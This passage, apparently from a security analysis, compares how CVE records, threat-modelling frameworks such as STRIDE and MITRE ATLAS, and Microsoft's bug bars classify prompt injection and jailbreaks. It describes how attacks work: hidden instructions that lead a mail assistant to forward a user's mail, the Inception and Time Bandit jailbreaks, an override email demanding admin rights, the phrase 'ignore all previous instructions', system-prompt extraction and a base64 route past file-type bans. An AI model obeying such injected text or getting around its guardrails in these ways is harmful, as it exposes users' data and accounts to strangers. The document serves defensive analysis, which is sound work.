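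If a record doesn't use the words "elevation of privilege", that is therefore weak evidence that nobody gained privileges. EchoLeak's record contains most of the information needed to answer the four questions. The attacker is unauthorized and needs no privileges beforehand, and the harm to confidentiality is high. The record labels the result "Information Disclosure", which is accurate and more informative than "Elevation of Privilege" would have been.

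But a label names only one effect, and an attack may have several. CoSnitch's label covers only disclosure, although the attack also poisons Copilot's memory, which is tampering in STRIDE because it changes stored data. Microsoft rated CoSnitch high for integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. The disclosure label fits better in STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2026), a September record of a command injection that harms only confidentiality and scores 5.3. McHugh proposes storing the attacker's aims as an ordered list, so an analyst could enter both the theft and the poisoned memory.

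Similar attacks can also get different labels. Lutra Security's *Microsoft Copilot Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) records a command injection from July with a score of 9.6. Action1's *CVE-2026-48561*, a security vendor's account of the same flaw, explains that a malicious website could make the Edge browser on Android send prompts to Copilot without confirmation. The Edge flaw is labelled code execution, while CoSnitch, a very similar case in which a link made Copilot run a prompt without confirmation, is labelled information disclosure. Perhaps the prompts in the Edge case could do more once they ran, but the published descriptions are too short to tell.

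The two records also differ on scope. Microsoft rated scope as changed for the Edge flaw but unchanged for CoSnitch, even though CoSnitch reached data in Google's services. Their other CVSS ratings are the same, so scope accounts for the whole difference between 8.8 and 9.6.

### What Microsoft labels elevation of privilege

Microsoft labelled at least four Copilot flaws as elevation of privilege in 2026. Its July 2 advisory applied the label to an open redirect in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a fault that lets a link to a trusted site send the visitor to an untrusted one. Lutra Security's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) describes another open redirect, from April. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot for iOS* (2026) describes improper access control, and GCVE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) describes command injection.

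None of these descriptions mentions a prompt. The GitHub Copilot flaw is the most likely to have involved one, because Microsoft has also classed prompt injections as command injection. But that class includes older attacks, in which an attacker's text becomes part of an operating system command. These four records don't show that Microsoft has ever called a prompt injection an elevation of privilege, and they are too few to rule it out.

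Little in the published fields clearly separates these flaws from others. A command injection reported in STAR Labs' *Microsoft Copilot* (2026) and a failure to validate input reported in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) have exactly the same CVSS ratings as the open redirects but different labels. The GitHub Copilot elevation reported in STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2026) has the same ratings as a code execution flaw reported in STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025). Microsoft labelled a February flaw reported in STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2026) a security feature bypass, though it has the same ratings as CoSnitch.

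| CVE record | Impact label | Weakness | Attacker needs privileges first? | Scope | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-41106 | Elevation of privilege | Open redirect | No | Changed | 9.3 |
| CVE-2026-33102 | Elevation of privilege | Open redirect | No | Changed | 9.3 |
| CVE-2026-41090 | Tampering | Command injection | No | Changed | 9.3 |
| CVE-2026-24307 | Information disclosure | Improper input validation | No | Changed | 9.3 |
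| CVE-2026-21257 | Elevation of privilege | Command injection | Yes, low | Unchanged | 8.0 |
| CVE-2025-64660 | Remote code execution | Improper access control | Yes, low | Unchanged | 8.0 |
| CVE-2026-21518 | Security feature bypass | Command injection | No | Unchanged | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-24301 (CoSnitch) | Information disclosure | Command injection | No | Unchanged | 8.8 |

Microsoft doesn't reserve the elevation-of-privilege label for flaws where the attacker already has an account and gains a more privileged one. The GitHub Copilot flaw fits that description, but the open redirects require no privileges. The weakness class doesn't explain the label either, since command injection appears in the table with four different labels and in the record of CVE-2025-53773 with a fifth. Scope seems the most relevant factor because it concerns whether a flaw in one component affects another, but it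 is unchanged for one of the elevation-of-privilege flaws and changed for the tampering flaw.

The label may depend on what the attacker gains. An open redirect can sometimes be used to steal a login token, which lets the thief act as the user. EchoLeak's attacker received certain data but did not gain control of the account. The records would make sense if Microsoft's staff use "Elevation of Privilege" when an attacker acquires a user's rights in general, and "Information Disclosure" when the attacker gets only certain data. This is only a guess, because the advisories don't explain what an attacker could do with the redirects.

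A search of CVE records for elevation of privilege in Copilot finds the redirects but misses EchoLeak, SearchLeak and CoSnitch. The label is therefore a poor guide to how often injected text has given someone access they lacked. The discoverers' accounts and the CVE fields for the attacker's starting privileges and the harm to confidentiality are more useful.

### A weakness class for prompt injection

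The CWE catalogue has a class for prompt injection, CWE-1427, but Microsoft didn't use it for any of these flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists EchoLeak under its original class, CWE-77. Microsoft later moved it to CWE-74, a broader class of injection faults. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes a newer flaw in almost the same words as EchoLeak, again beginning with "AI command injection", and lists it under CWE-77.

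When Microsoft reclassified EchoLeak, its impact and score of 9.3 stayed the same. Using CWE-1427 would probably not change them either, because the weakness class describes the cause. It would still make the records more useful, because readers could tell at once whether the GitHub Copilot elevation involved a prompt, and wouldn't have to follow a reference to learn that CVE-2025-53773 did.

It wouldn't settle whether an attack was an elevation of privilege, because Helen's forwarded mail and her false summary would both belong in CWE-1427.

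### A jailbreak published as a vulnerability

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes notes on software vulnerabilities, has also published notes on jailbreaks that, unlike the cases above, didn't reach anyone's data or computer. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers two of them. One, called Inception, asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second scenario inside it, where its safety rules supposedly don't apply. The other starts by asking the model how it should not reply to a request.

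Inception worked on eight companies' services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the other jailbreak worked on seven of them. Nearly the same wording worked on each service, which the CERT Coordination Center took as a sign of a systemic weakness. It described the jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own", but thought the risk was greater because they worked on so many services. It was concerned about the content that users could obtain, such as instructions for making weapons or writing malware.

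The note has no CVE number, CVSS score or impact label like Microsoft's. In the machine-readable version, CERT Coordination Center identifies Inception by its own number, VU#667211. It describes the effect as a bypass of safety guardrails and doesn't claim that the user gains any privilege. Three months earlier, CERT Coordination Center's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) used similar language for Time Bandit, a jailbreak that works by asking questions about a particular period in history.

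"Bypass" describes these attacks better than "elevation". If Microsoft's labels had to cover jailbreaks of an ordinary chatbot, "Security Feature Bypass" would be the natural choice.

CERT Coordination Center printed only DeepSeek's reply. The report had apparently included what looked like DeepSeek's system prompt and internal parameters. DeepSeek said the model had made these up, so no information had leaked. It called this "a traditional jailbreak attack", not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, but promised to keep improving the model's protections. Its reply suggests it would have taken a real leak more seriously as a security flaw. The note lists DeepSeek's service among those that Inception affects, but gives the company's status as "Not Affected".

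## Where threat-modelling frameworks file the two attacks

CVE records classify flaws that people have already found, while threat modellers classify attacks earlier, often before anyone has written the code. They diagram the system's parts and the data passing between them, then ask which STRIDE threats apply to each part. Several published threat models do this for systems that contain language models, but they differ in how they classify prompt injection and jailbreaks.

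### Six mappings

Tampering is the most common choice for prompt injection. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI assistants to outside tools. The paper lists 57 threats and assigns each a single STRIDE category. Twenty-two are tampering, including prompt injection and tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. Only five are elevation of privilege, including the confused deputy and "excessive agency", OWASP's term for a model with too much power to act on its own.

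*Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, a peer-reviewed 2025 paper by Nagaraja and Bahsi, also classifies prompt injection as tampering, and it classifies jailbreaks the same way. It reserves elevation of privilege for cases where attackers exploit weak access controls, such as a poorly secured API key, to change the model's settings or read sensitive data.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, did the opposite. They adapted each STRIDE category to AI and renamed elevation of privilege "Alignment Bypass", stating that "Bypassing safety guardrails constitutes privilege escalation". Brodt and colleagues defend this view at length, but *STRIDE-AI* gives no argument for it. The new name also covers only one of McHugh's two senses of privilege escalation and leaves no obvious place for the other, capability abuse.

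The threat model for LlmGuard, a software library that screens the inputs and outputs of language models, lists prompt injection as tampering and "Jailbreak, instruction override" as elevation of privilege. It does not explain the distinction, which is hard to apply because the threat model also defines direct prompt injection as instructions meant to override the system's behaviour. The prompt "ignore all previous instructions" could belong in either category.

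The security company Sophos classifies prompt injection inconsistently. The table in its article lists it under spoofing and tampering, but the text lists it under spoofing and information disclosure. Sophos counts jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. It also warns that a prompt could trick a model into making queries it would otherwise not be allowed to make. That sounds a lot like elevation of privilege, but Sophos doesn't put it in that category.

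Another peer-reviewed paper, *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), studies the customized versions of ChatGPT that outside developers can publish. It has no separate entry for jailbreaks or prompt injection. It classifies stealing a system prompt as information disclosure. Its two examples of elevation of privilege are taking over a user's account on another service and breaking out of the virtual machine in which ChatGPT runs code.

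| Framework | Date | Prompt injection | Jailbreak | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos | Undated; OWASP's first list for language models was in draft | Spoofing and tampering (table); spoofing and information disclosure (text) | Same as prompt injection | It can cause inappropriate responses or leak information |
| LlmGuard | Undated | Tampering | Elevation of privilege | None |
| Nagaraja and Bahsi | 2025 | Tampering, and a route to information disclosure | Tampering | The system accepts harmful instructions through poorly checked input |
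| Tao and colleagues | 2025 | No separate entry | No separate entry | None |
| Huang and colleagues | 2026 | Tampering | No separate entry | Malicious prompts manipulate the model or leak data |
| Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz | 2026 | Elevation of privilege, when it bypasses alignment | Elevation of privilege | Getting past guardrails is privilege escalation |

### Technique or result

Much of the disagreement comes from whether these authors classify an attack by its technique or by its result. Those who go by technique count malicious input as tampering, whatever happens next. Those who go by result count the attack as elevation of privilege if someone ends up doing something they had no right to do.

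Huang and colleagues mostly classify attacks by technique. They describe remote code execution as "Complete system control" but still call it tampering, although a remote internet user running commands is Shostack's textbook example of elevation of privilege. They also classify SQL injection and command injection as tampering. Tao and colleagues classify attacks by result, so they have no entry for prompt injection, which an attacker might use to reach several of the outcomes on their list.

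*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) takes the result-based view that an attacker who injects a task escalates their privileges if the agent carries it out using a privileged tool that is off limits to the attacker. In its example, a user asks an agent for recent news, and the agent's web search returns a malicious page with a hidden instruction to delete all the user's files. The agent obeys by calling its command-line tool. This is an escalation because the website's owner had no access to the user's computer. If the hidden instruction had only asked for a more cheerful summary, the technique would have been the same, but the agent would not have called a privileged tool, so there would have been no escalation.

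STRIDE defines each category as the violation of a property, such as integrity or authorization, which favours classifying attacks by their result. Prompt injection is therefore less clearly tampering than it first appears. The stranger who emailed Helen altered nothing of hers and was entitled to write and send the message. Likewise, someone who types a jailbreak into a chatbot is using the text box for its intended purpose.

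Calling either attack tampering means saying that the attacker modified the model's instructions. That is reasonable, because if a system confuses input with code, adding input can amount to changing the code. But the change to the instructions is itself a result of the attack, and it happens before Helen's mail is forwarded.

The choice of security properties can also make tampering and elevation of privilege harder to distinguish. Tao and colleagues replace STRIDE's six properties with the common set of confidentiality, integrity and availability. This set doesn't include authorization, so they pair both tampering and elevation of privilege with integrity. An analyst using these properties has less reason to ask who was allowed to do what.

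People who classify by result can still disagree about whose authority matters. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) defines elevation of privilege as an agent exceeding its delegated authority, for example by using a permission it was not granted or by overspending its budget. This definition excludes forwarding Helen's mail, because her assistant had permission to forward it.

### One email, part by part

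A single injection can belong to several categories in turn. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a systematic review of threats to language model systems, allows for this by associating each risk with one or more STRIDE categories. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs agents, gets a similar result by looking at each boundary separately:

- Untrusted text enters the prompt and the model treats it as a trusted instruction: tampering.
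- An argument that the model or user controls reaches a function that runs code: tampering again, in a category of its own.
- A file path or sandbox setting gives access to resources on the host computer: elevation of privilege.

The stranger's email can be followed through Helen's assistant in the same way:

| Part of the system | What happens there | STRIDE category |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger | Sends an email from their own address | None (spoofing, if they forge the sender) |
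| Text passing from the mailbox to the model | The hidden instruction enters the context window alongside Helen's request | Tampering |
| The model | It adds the stranger's task to Helen's and calls the forwarding tool with the stranger's address | Tampering |
| The mail server | It forwards a month of mail on Helen's credentials | Elevation of privilege |
| Mail passing from the server to the stranger | Private messages reach someone with no right to read them | Information disclosure |
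| The server's log | It records an action by Helen's account and may contain no sign that the stranger caused it | Repudiation |

If the instruction had been to delete the mailbox, denial of service would be on the list too.

A framework with one cell for prompt injection can represent only one of these rows. Huang and colleagues chose an early one, while Microsoft's "Information Disclosure" label for EchoLeak matches one near the end. Each accurately describes part of an attack. To tell whether privilege was elevated, one has to look at the row where the system checks somebody's authority. In Helen's case, the mail server does that check.

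A jailbreak of an ordinary chatbot would have a much shorter table, with no row in which the system checks anyone's authority.

### A chatbot that claimed to grant administrator rights

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their framework on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read emails from customers. One email contained fragments of an instruction to enter "maintenance mode", make the user "angry_customer" an administrator and print the user database. The chatbot replied that it had granted the rights, and it listed usernames and passwords.

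The paper describes no tool that the chatbot could have used to change accounts, and the test involved no real user data, so the model may have only written what a successful override would look like. If an account had really changed, this would be a very clear case of vertical escalation. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz counted an attack as successful if the chatbot strayed from its job, disclosed its system prompt or produced prohibited content, none of which requires a change in anyone's permissions.

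The researchers ran 50 adversarial prompts three times each. The success rate fell from 80% to 15% after they stripped markup from retrieved documents and placed each email between markers identifying it as an email. The drop is encouraging, but it comes from one small model in one sandbox.

These measures clean and label the input, although one might expect a threat model that files an attack under elevation of privilege to recommend a permission check. LlmGuard recommends input validation and sanitization against tampering. The two frameworks label prompt injection differently but recommend similar defences, probably because Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz had redefined elevation as a fault in the model's behaviour.

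### How the diagram affects the answer

Nagaraja and Bahsi used a version of STRIDE in which each kind of element in the diagram is subject to only some of the six threats. They considered treating the language model as a data store, for which the main threats would have been tampering, repudiation, information disclosure and denial of service. They chose to treat it as a process because it actively handles requests, and this added spoofing and elevation of privilege.

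Their model ran on the healthcare organization's own infrastructure. If the organization had used another company's model over the internet, they would have drawn it as an external entity, with spoofing and repudiation as the main threats. So moving the model to someone else's servers can remove elevation of privilege from the list of threats to the model, even though a malicious document could harm patients just as much.

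They also listed prompt injection both on the flow of text from the user to the web application and on the model itself, because each allows a different defence. A security team can filter incoming text, and data scientists can fine-tune the model to reject bad prompts. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that these teams often work independently. Listing the attack twice helps to involve both, but neither defence checks whether the person behind a request is allowed to see a patient's record.

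GTKlondike, in *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, written for the AI Village security community, gets to that check by going through the system one trust boundary at a time:

1. Between the model and outside sources of text, such as users, websites and emails.
2. Between the model and the functions it can call.
3. Between the model and private data.

Prompt injection crosses the boundary with outside text, and GTKlondike includes cases where users "jailbreak" the model by overriding the system prompt. GTKlondike says developers can do little about prompt injection directly, and advises them to treat all model output as untrusted and put their controls at the other two boundaries. Since language models "have no concept of authorization or confidentiality", an application should treat the model's access to data like an ordinary user's and check it outside the model.

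This approach is more useful than a table that assigns each attack one category, because an engineer who follows it will check the model's requests for data and actions whether or not they classify the injection as tampering.

### MITRE ATLAS

Other frameworks don't require choosing a STRIDE category. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, separates an attacker's goals at a given stage of an attack ("tactics") from the ways of achieving them ("techniques"). One technique can serve several tactics.

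MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* links jailbreaks to two tactics. Attackers may use a jailbreak for "Defense Evasion", to get past the model's guardrails and make it reveal information or generate harmful content. They may also use one for "Privilege Escalation", to invoke tools or perform actions. PromptRiskDB, a site that reproduces entries from MITRE's ATLAS, lists the same two tactics.

On this account, getting a napalm recipe from a model is an evasion, and talking Freysa into transferring its cryptocurrency is an escalation. This is better than putting every jailbreak in one category because it classifies each attack by what the attacker can reach through the model.

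However, neither tactic fits perfectly. MITRE describes Defense Evasion as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, and a model's refusal isn't a detector. Trend Micro's Japanese-language *MITRE ATLASとは何か?* (2025) gives the definition of Privilege Escalation as getting higher permissions on an organization's systems or network. Its examples include administrator accounts and accounts that can perform a specific function. Someone who jailbreaks an agent can use such an account without holding it, which is the confused deputy problem again.

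The April 2025 edition of ATLAS listed prompt injection under "Execution", according to a later part of Trend Micro's guide. That category also included tricking a user into opening a malicious file and abusing a command interpreter. Brodt and colleagues placed injection one step earlier, at initial access. In both schemes, injection is how the attacker's instructions enter the system or start to run, and any gain in privilege is a separate event.

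ATLAS takes more effort than STRIDE, and Shostack rates the effort of both learning and using it as high. It also describes what attackers do, whereas STRIDE starts from the properties a system should have. An engineer can find the right entry for a jailbreak in ATLAS without having written down which users may invoke which tools.

### OWASP's list

OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications lists prompt injection first, as a separate risk. Prompt injection is a technique, while "sensitive information disclosure" is a result and "excessive agency" is a design weakness that makes other attacks worse. The attack on Helen's mailbox involves all three, so an analyst can record each one without deciding which is the real category.

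The excessive agency entry is especially relevant to elevation of privilege, because an injection can give an attacker only the powers the assistant has. Nagaraja and Bahsi found no direct equivalent in the edition of ATLAS they used in 2024, so they had to add excessive agency to their list of attacks.

This flexibility also lets entries overlap. For example, Shostack notes that OWASP has separate entries for sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage, although both are information disclosure in STRIDE. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) proposes links between the list and older categories, including one from OWASP's prompt injection entry to the injection flaws of traditional web applications. Web developers can learn from this link what kind of mistake to look for, but not what an attacker would gain, because SQL injection, like prompt injection, can have many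 different results.

### PHANTOM-B

Shostack, who helped popularize STRIDE, designed a separate list for language models called PHANTOM-B. The name stands for prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. He thinks STRIDE may not always address threats unique to these models, and that a single-purpose tool can do this better. He compares PHANTOM-B to a fixed camera lens for examining the language model.

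He intends the letters as "prompts, rather than categories". An engineer starts with a question such as "How could someone prompt inject?" and looks for specific cases. They don't have to find a "cubbyhole" for a threat they already know about. On this view, arguing over whether an injection is spoofing or tampering would waste time, because the list is meant to help people think of the attack, and by then somebody already has.

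Classifying an attack under P tells the reader very little about its consequences, though. Shostack imagines a company that uses a language model to process expenses. An employee submits a claim for a stay at the Ritz, with a note saying that their grandmother found it better to approve such expenses than to flag them for management. With no other controls, the claim goes through. The employee has used an approval power that presumably belonged to somebody else. That is elevation of privilege by the four questions, but "prompt injection" describes only how they did it.

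PHANTOM-B covers the missing part under other letters. Over-reliance includes the danger that a model running with someone's credentials can do anything those credentials allow, and missing security engineering is a catch-all for ordinary precautions. Shostack says that STRIDE still applies to the entire system. A team that uses both loses little, but one that replaced STRIDE with PHANTOM-B would have no letter that directly covers who is authorized to do what.

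### ASTRIDE

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps all six STRIDE categories and adds an A for "AI Agent-Specific Attacks", which includes prompt injection, context poisoning, unsafe tool invocation and "reasoning subversion". Bandara and colleagues argue that existing methods don't natively support such threats and depend on experts inspecting designs by hand, so serious problems may go unnoticed until late in development.

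Bandara and colleagues' platform automates the inspection. Several AI models that can read images list the threats they find in a diagram of the system, and a further model combines the lists. They trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams with threats marked on them. In one example, a model that had found only prompt injection before this training also found context poisoning and unsafe tool invocation afterwards.

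This suggests training taught the models to look for the new threats. It is weak evidence that the new category is a good one, because the training diagrams already contained it. The evaluation relies on example diagrams and on training losses that show signs of overfitting, and it doesn't compare ASTRIDE with ordinary STRIDE when engineers use them.

The A category also differs from the other six, which each correspond to a property that an attack violates. A only indicates that the attack involves an agent, and it groups a technique, prompt injection, with one of its possible results, unsafe tool invocation. When the stranger's email makes Helen's assistant forward her mail, the tool call could go under A or under elevation of privilege, and an analyst who chose A would have no property to restore. The trained model's suggestions for the example diagram included access control for calls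 to outside services, the standard remedy for elevation of privilege.

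## How Microsoft's bug bar decides

Threat modellers can list one injected email under several categories, but a vendor has to decide whether to fix the reported flaw and how soon. Microsoft decides with its bug bars, which are published rules on what counts as a vulnerability and how severe it is. It has separate bug bars for Windows, online services and AI systems, and the AI one lists prompt injection under "inference manipulation", not elevation of privilege. But the severity rating depends on whether the attacker reached someone else's data or used someone else's authority, so the most serious ratings go to attacks that would also count as elevation of privilege under the four questions.

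Researchers send their reports to the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC). For consumer Copilot, the terms of Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* call for steps that reproduce the problem on the latest version, a description of how the attacker gets in, and the conversation ID. MSRC staff use the bug bars as guidelines to rate the flaw from Low to Critical, and also consider how easy it is to exploit. Since February 2025, they have judged reports on consumer Copilot by both the AI and the online-services rules, as Microsoft announced in *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program*.

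### The rules of 2019 and 2023

To cover flaws in machine learning, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to Microsoft's bug bar. It lists nine threats, such as poisoning a model's training data, but doesn't rate their severity. It omits prompt injection because it predates chatbots that people could attack this way.

The nearest equivalent is adversarial perturbation, in which an attacker subtly changes an input to get the answer they want, such as making a spam filter reject a harmless email. Marshall and colleagues said this breaches the integrity of the model's input, but that the result "isn't necessarily an access violation or EOP" (elevation of privilege). They already distinguished a manipulated answer from a gain in access, though by writing "necessarily" they allowed for an attack that achieves both.

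Microsoft published severity rules for AI on August 8, 2023, and explained them in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. They had three new categories:

- **Inference manipulation:** changing a model's response to a particular request without changing the model.
- **Model manipulation:** interfering with a model's training.
- **Inferential information disclosure:** using a model's responses to work out something about its training data, its internal design or other people's inputs.

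The first category contained "command injection". Microsoft chose this term over "prompt injection" to make clear that getting text into a prompt is not a vulnerability in itself. The text had to change the model's behaviour substantially, for example by making it perform a completely different task. Even then, the attack was out of scope if only the attacker saw the manipulated response. Severity was higher if other people saw the response or were affected by decisions based on it.

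The new categories supplemented the old ones. Stealing a model's stored weights through a badly configured storage account is ordinary information disclosure, and altering the weights is tampering. Microsoft gave no example of elevation of privilege, but it said that the existing categories automatically apply to AI systems. An AI product can therefore have an elevation-of-privilege flaw even though the AI bug bar has no such category. The Copilot flaws that received that label in 2026 are consistent with this.

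### What counts as a vulnerability now

Microsoft has since returned to the term "prompt injection" and narrowed the definition. The injected instructions must now produce unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact", so making the model perform a different task is no longer enough. The rating depends on the impact:

| What the injection lets an attacker do | What the victim has to do | Rating |
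|---|---|---|
| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | Nothing | Critical |
| The same | Something, such as one or more clicks | Important |
| Influence or manipulate the output | – | "Content-related issue", with no severity |

The top two rows come close to a definition of elevation of privilege, because they require the attacker to use access that belongs to another user. They also cover the confused deputy, because they apply even when the agent has full permission to perform the action. The bug bar doesn't define "privileged actions", but a Microsoft blog post on indirect injection (2025) gives examples of unintended actions with a security impact. An assistant might send phishing links to the victim's colleagues from the victim's account, or run an attacker's commands with the victim's permissions.

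The bug bar's example of prompt injection is an instruction override, in which untrusted text contradicts the system prompt and the model wrongly gives the text priority. But Microsoft assigns no severity to the override itself. A student who got the maths tutor to give away answers would have broken the developer's rule, but Microsoft would not give this a severity rating.

Microsoft's rules for online services use the term "elevation of privilege" to rate older kinds of injection. An SQL or command injection is Critical if it leads to elevation of privilege in a different tenant (one customer organization's separate part of a cloud service), and Important if the elevation stays within the same tenant. Microsoft thus uses both terms for one attack, with injection as the cause and elevation of privilege as the consequence. The AI rules have the same structure but use other words for the consequence.

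### Harmful content and system prompts

Microsoft assesses harmful content separately, under its principles for responsible AI. Researchers can report such content through MSRC's portal by selecting "AI derived harm" as the impact, but these reports typically don't earn an award under Microsoft's Copilot bounty. So a jailbreak that yields a napalm recipe has no security severity, although Microsoft may still act on it.

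Microsoft's security software labels jailbreaks differently from the bug bar. Its alert for a blocked jailbreak attempt is rated medium severity and lists the MITRE tactics "Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion". The two labels are compatible because Microsoft uses the alert to warn a security team about what an attacker may be trying to do, and the bug bar to rate what a flaw has let somebody do.

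Extracting the system prompt is "not in scope" in Microsoft's current rules, however sensitive the prompt is. This appears to be a change, because the 2023 announcement listed system prompts among the data whose sensitivity would determine severity. Extracting another user's input, by contrast, is rated Important if the input is confidential and Low if it isn't.

The exclusion fits the common advice not to put secrets in a system prompt, but it is blunt. If a developer puts a PIN there anyway, leaking it is out of scope under this row, even if the PIN could open something valuable. If an attacker then used the PIN to get into another person's account, that could presumably be reported as a separate flaw under the ordinary access control rules.

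### Four sample reports

Suppose MSRC receives four reports about a mail assistant like Helen's. In the first two, the attacker is the assistant's own user. In the other two, a stranger hid instructions in an email to Helen.

| Report | Does it affect another user? | Result under the AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| A user gets a napalm recipe | No | Content-related issue |
| A user gets the system prompt | No | Not in scope |
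| The assistant falsely tells Helen that her meeting is cancelled | Yes | Content-related issue |
| The assistant forwards a month of Helen's mail to the stranger | Yes | Critical, or Important if Helen has to click something |

The forwarded mail is the only report with a severity and the only clear elevation of privilege. The false summary is harder to judge. The attacker manipulated what another person saw, which in 2023 would have been a reason for a higher severity. Under the current table, it counts only as influencing the output. That classification is right if the question is whether the attacker gained access, but the false summary may still cause Helen to miss her meeting.

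The same injected text that is a content issue in one product could be a vulnerability in another where software acts on the output. For example, if David C's recruiting system books interviews automatically, the candidate with the hidden instruction has arguably performed a privileged action on the recruiter's behalf.

What counts as interaction isn't always clear, either. Helen has to ask for a summary before the assistant reads the stranger's email, but she would have done that anyway. HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click* (2026) describes EchoLeak as requiring no interaction, even though its victim also had to ask Copilot something. By that standard, Helen's request doesn't count as interaction, so the forwarded mail is Critical.

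Microsoft lowers the AI rating to Important if the attack requires a single click on a link. Its Windows rules don't count clicking a link as "extensive" interaction, so a remote elevation of privilege on a user's computer that requires a click can remain Critical. Reclassifying the same attack from "inference manipulation" to "elevation of privilege" could therefore raise its severity.

Published ratings don't always match the table. SearchLeak required one click, which should make it Important. CPO Magazine's *"SearchLeak" Copilot Vulnerability Chain* reports that Microsoft classed it as critical. But Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that the critical rating came from Varonis, and that Microsoft's CVSS score was medium because the attack required a click. If Microsoft did rate it Critical, its staff may have applied the online-services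 rules, which put more weight on how sensitive the data is, or used their discretion.

### What the bounty pays for

The terms of Microsoft's Copilot bounty program, which pays researchers who report vulnerabilities, exclude prompt injections that "do not have a security impact on users other than the attacker". In December 2024, Microsoft excluded injections used for decisions that affected only the attacker. The current terms also require the effect on someone else to be a security impact.

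A Microsoft bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that organizations use, had the same exclusion. Microsoft says the bounty ran from February 17 to March 18, 2026, was open only to participants in a live hacking event, and paid only for Critical and Important flaws.

The consumer programme's awards depend on the type of vulnerability as well as its severity. The ranges below reflect the quality of the report:

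| Award category | Critical | Important |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $10,000–$30,000 | $10,000–$20,000 |
| SQL and command injection | $10,000–$20,000 | $4,000–$10,000 |
| Improper access control | $6,000–$20,000 | $2,000–$10,000 |
| Information disclosure | $4,000–$12,000 | $2,000–$6,000 |
| Inference manipulation | $2,000–$8,000 | $1,250–$4,000 |

Elevation of privilege isn't a category in these bounty terms. An excellent report of a Critical flaw earns $8,000 as inference manipulation and $20,000 as command injection. Microsoft's CVE records often describe attacks through Copilot prompts as command injection. Microsoft pays the highest award a report qualifies for, so a researcher who showed that an attack fit both categories would receive the larger award. Microsoft doesn't explain in the terms when a prompt injection counts as both.

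### When the tool works as designed

Under the Windows bug bar, if an attacker can combine a vulnerability with "By-Design behavior" (features working as intended) to achieve something in a higher class, Microsoft rates the vulnerability at the higher class. The bug bar's example is an elevation of privilege that leads to remote code execution. Rating the flaw in isolation would understate the danger, because the attacker can use the intended behaviour even if it needs no repair.

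This reasoning fits an injection combined with an agent's tools. The forwarding tool in Helen's assistant works properly, and without tools the stranger's text could only change what the assistant writes. Together, the text and the tool give the stranger a month of her mail. If Microsoft ignored the tool because it was there by design, it would rate very few prompt injections as serious, since agents do most of their damage with tools that work properly.

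Microsoft doesn't need to copy the provision into its AI rules, because those rules already rate the combined effect. The Windows wording also wouldn't quite work there, because it requires an existing vulnerability. Under the AI rules, an injection that has no security impact on its own isn't a vulnerability until the tool is taken into account.

Deciding which tools to count is difficult because one customer may connect an assistant to a calendar and another may connect it to a payment system. If every conceivable tool counted, any model that sometimes obeys injected text would have a Critical flaw. It seems reasonable to count the tools that come with a product and those its maker expects customers to connect. A customer who builds an unusually dangerous agent is responsible for any other tools it uses. Microsoft's bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot similarly excluded flaws in user-created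 agents with an insecure design or implementation.

A safeguard built into the design can also affect the rating. If the forwarding tool always shows Helen what it will send and waits for her approval, the attack requires her click, so the rating falls to Important.

Microsoft's Windows rules also list, under elevation of privilege, Windows Store and mobile apps that use the device's location or text messaging without informing the user. An assistant that silently forwards mail, as in Helen's case, does something similar. The match isn't exact, because the entry concerns what the app does, not what an outsider gains through it. Still, it suggests that Microsoft doesn't limit the term to attackers who acquire a new account or rank.

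Rating the combined effect also influences how Microsoft fixes these flaws. Microsoft tries to design its products so that a successful injection causes no security impact, rather than relying on blocking every injection. When the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could send data out through the web address of an image, Microsoft blocked that method with a deterministic defence, meaning one that works whatever the model does. It took similar steps against certain untrusted links. The model might still follow instructions in a stranger's text, but if the text can't cause a leak or an unauthorized action, the injection is no longer a vulnerability by Microsoft's definition.

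### John Russell's four reports

In January 2026, the security engineer John Russell publicly disputed Microsoft's decision to close four reports about Copilot. The IT company TecnetOne describes his findings as follows:

- Direct and indirect prompt injection exposed the system prompt.
- A user could get around the ban on certain file types by encoding a file in base64, which represents any file as plain text, and rebuilding it during the session.
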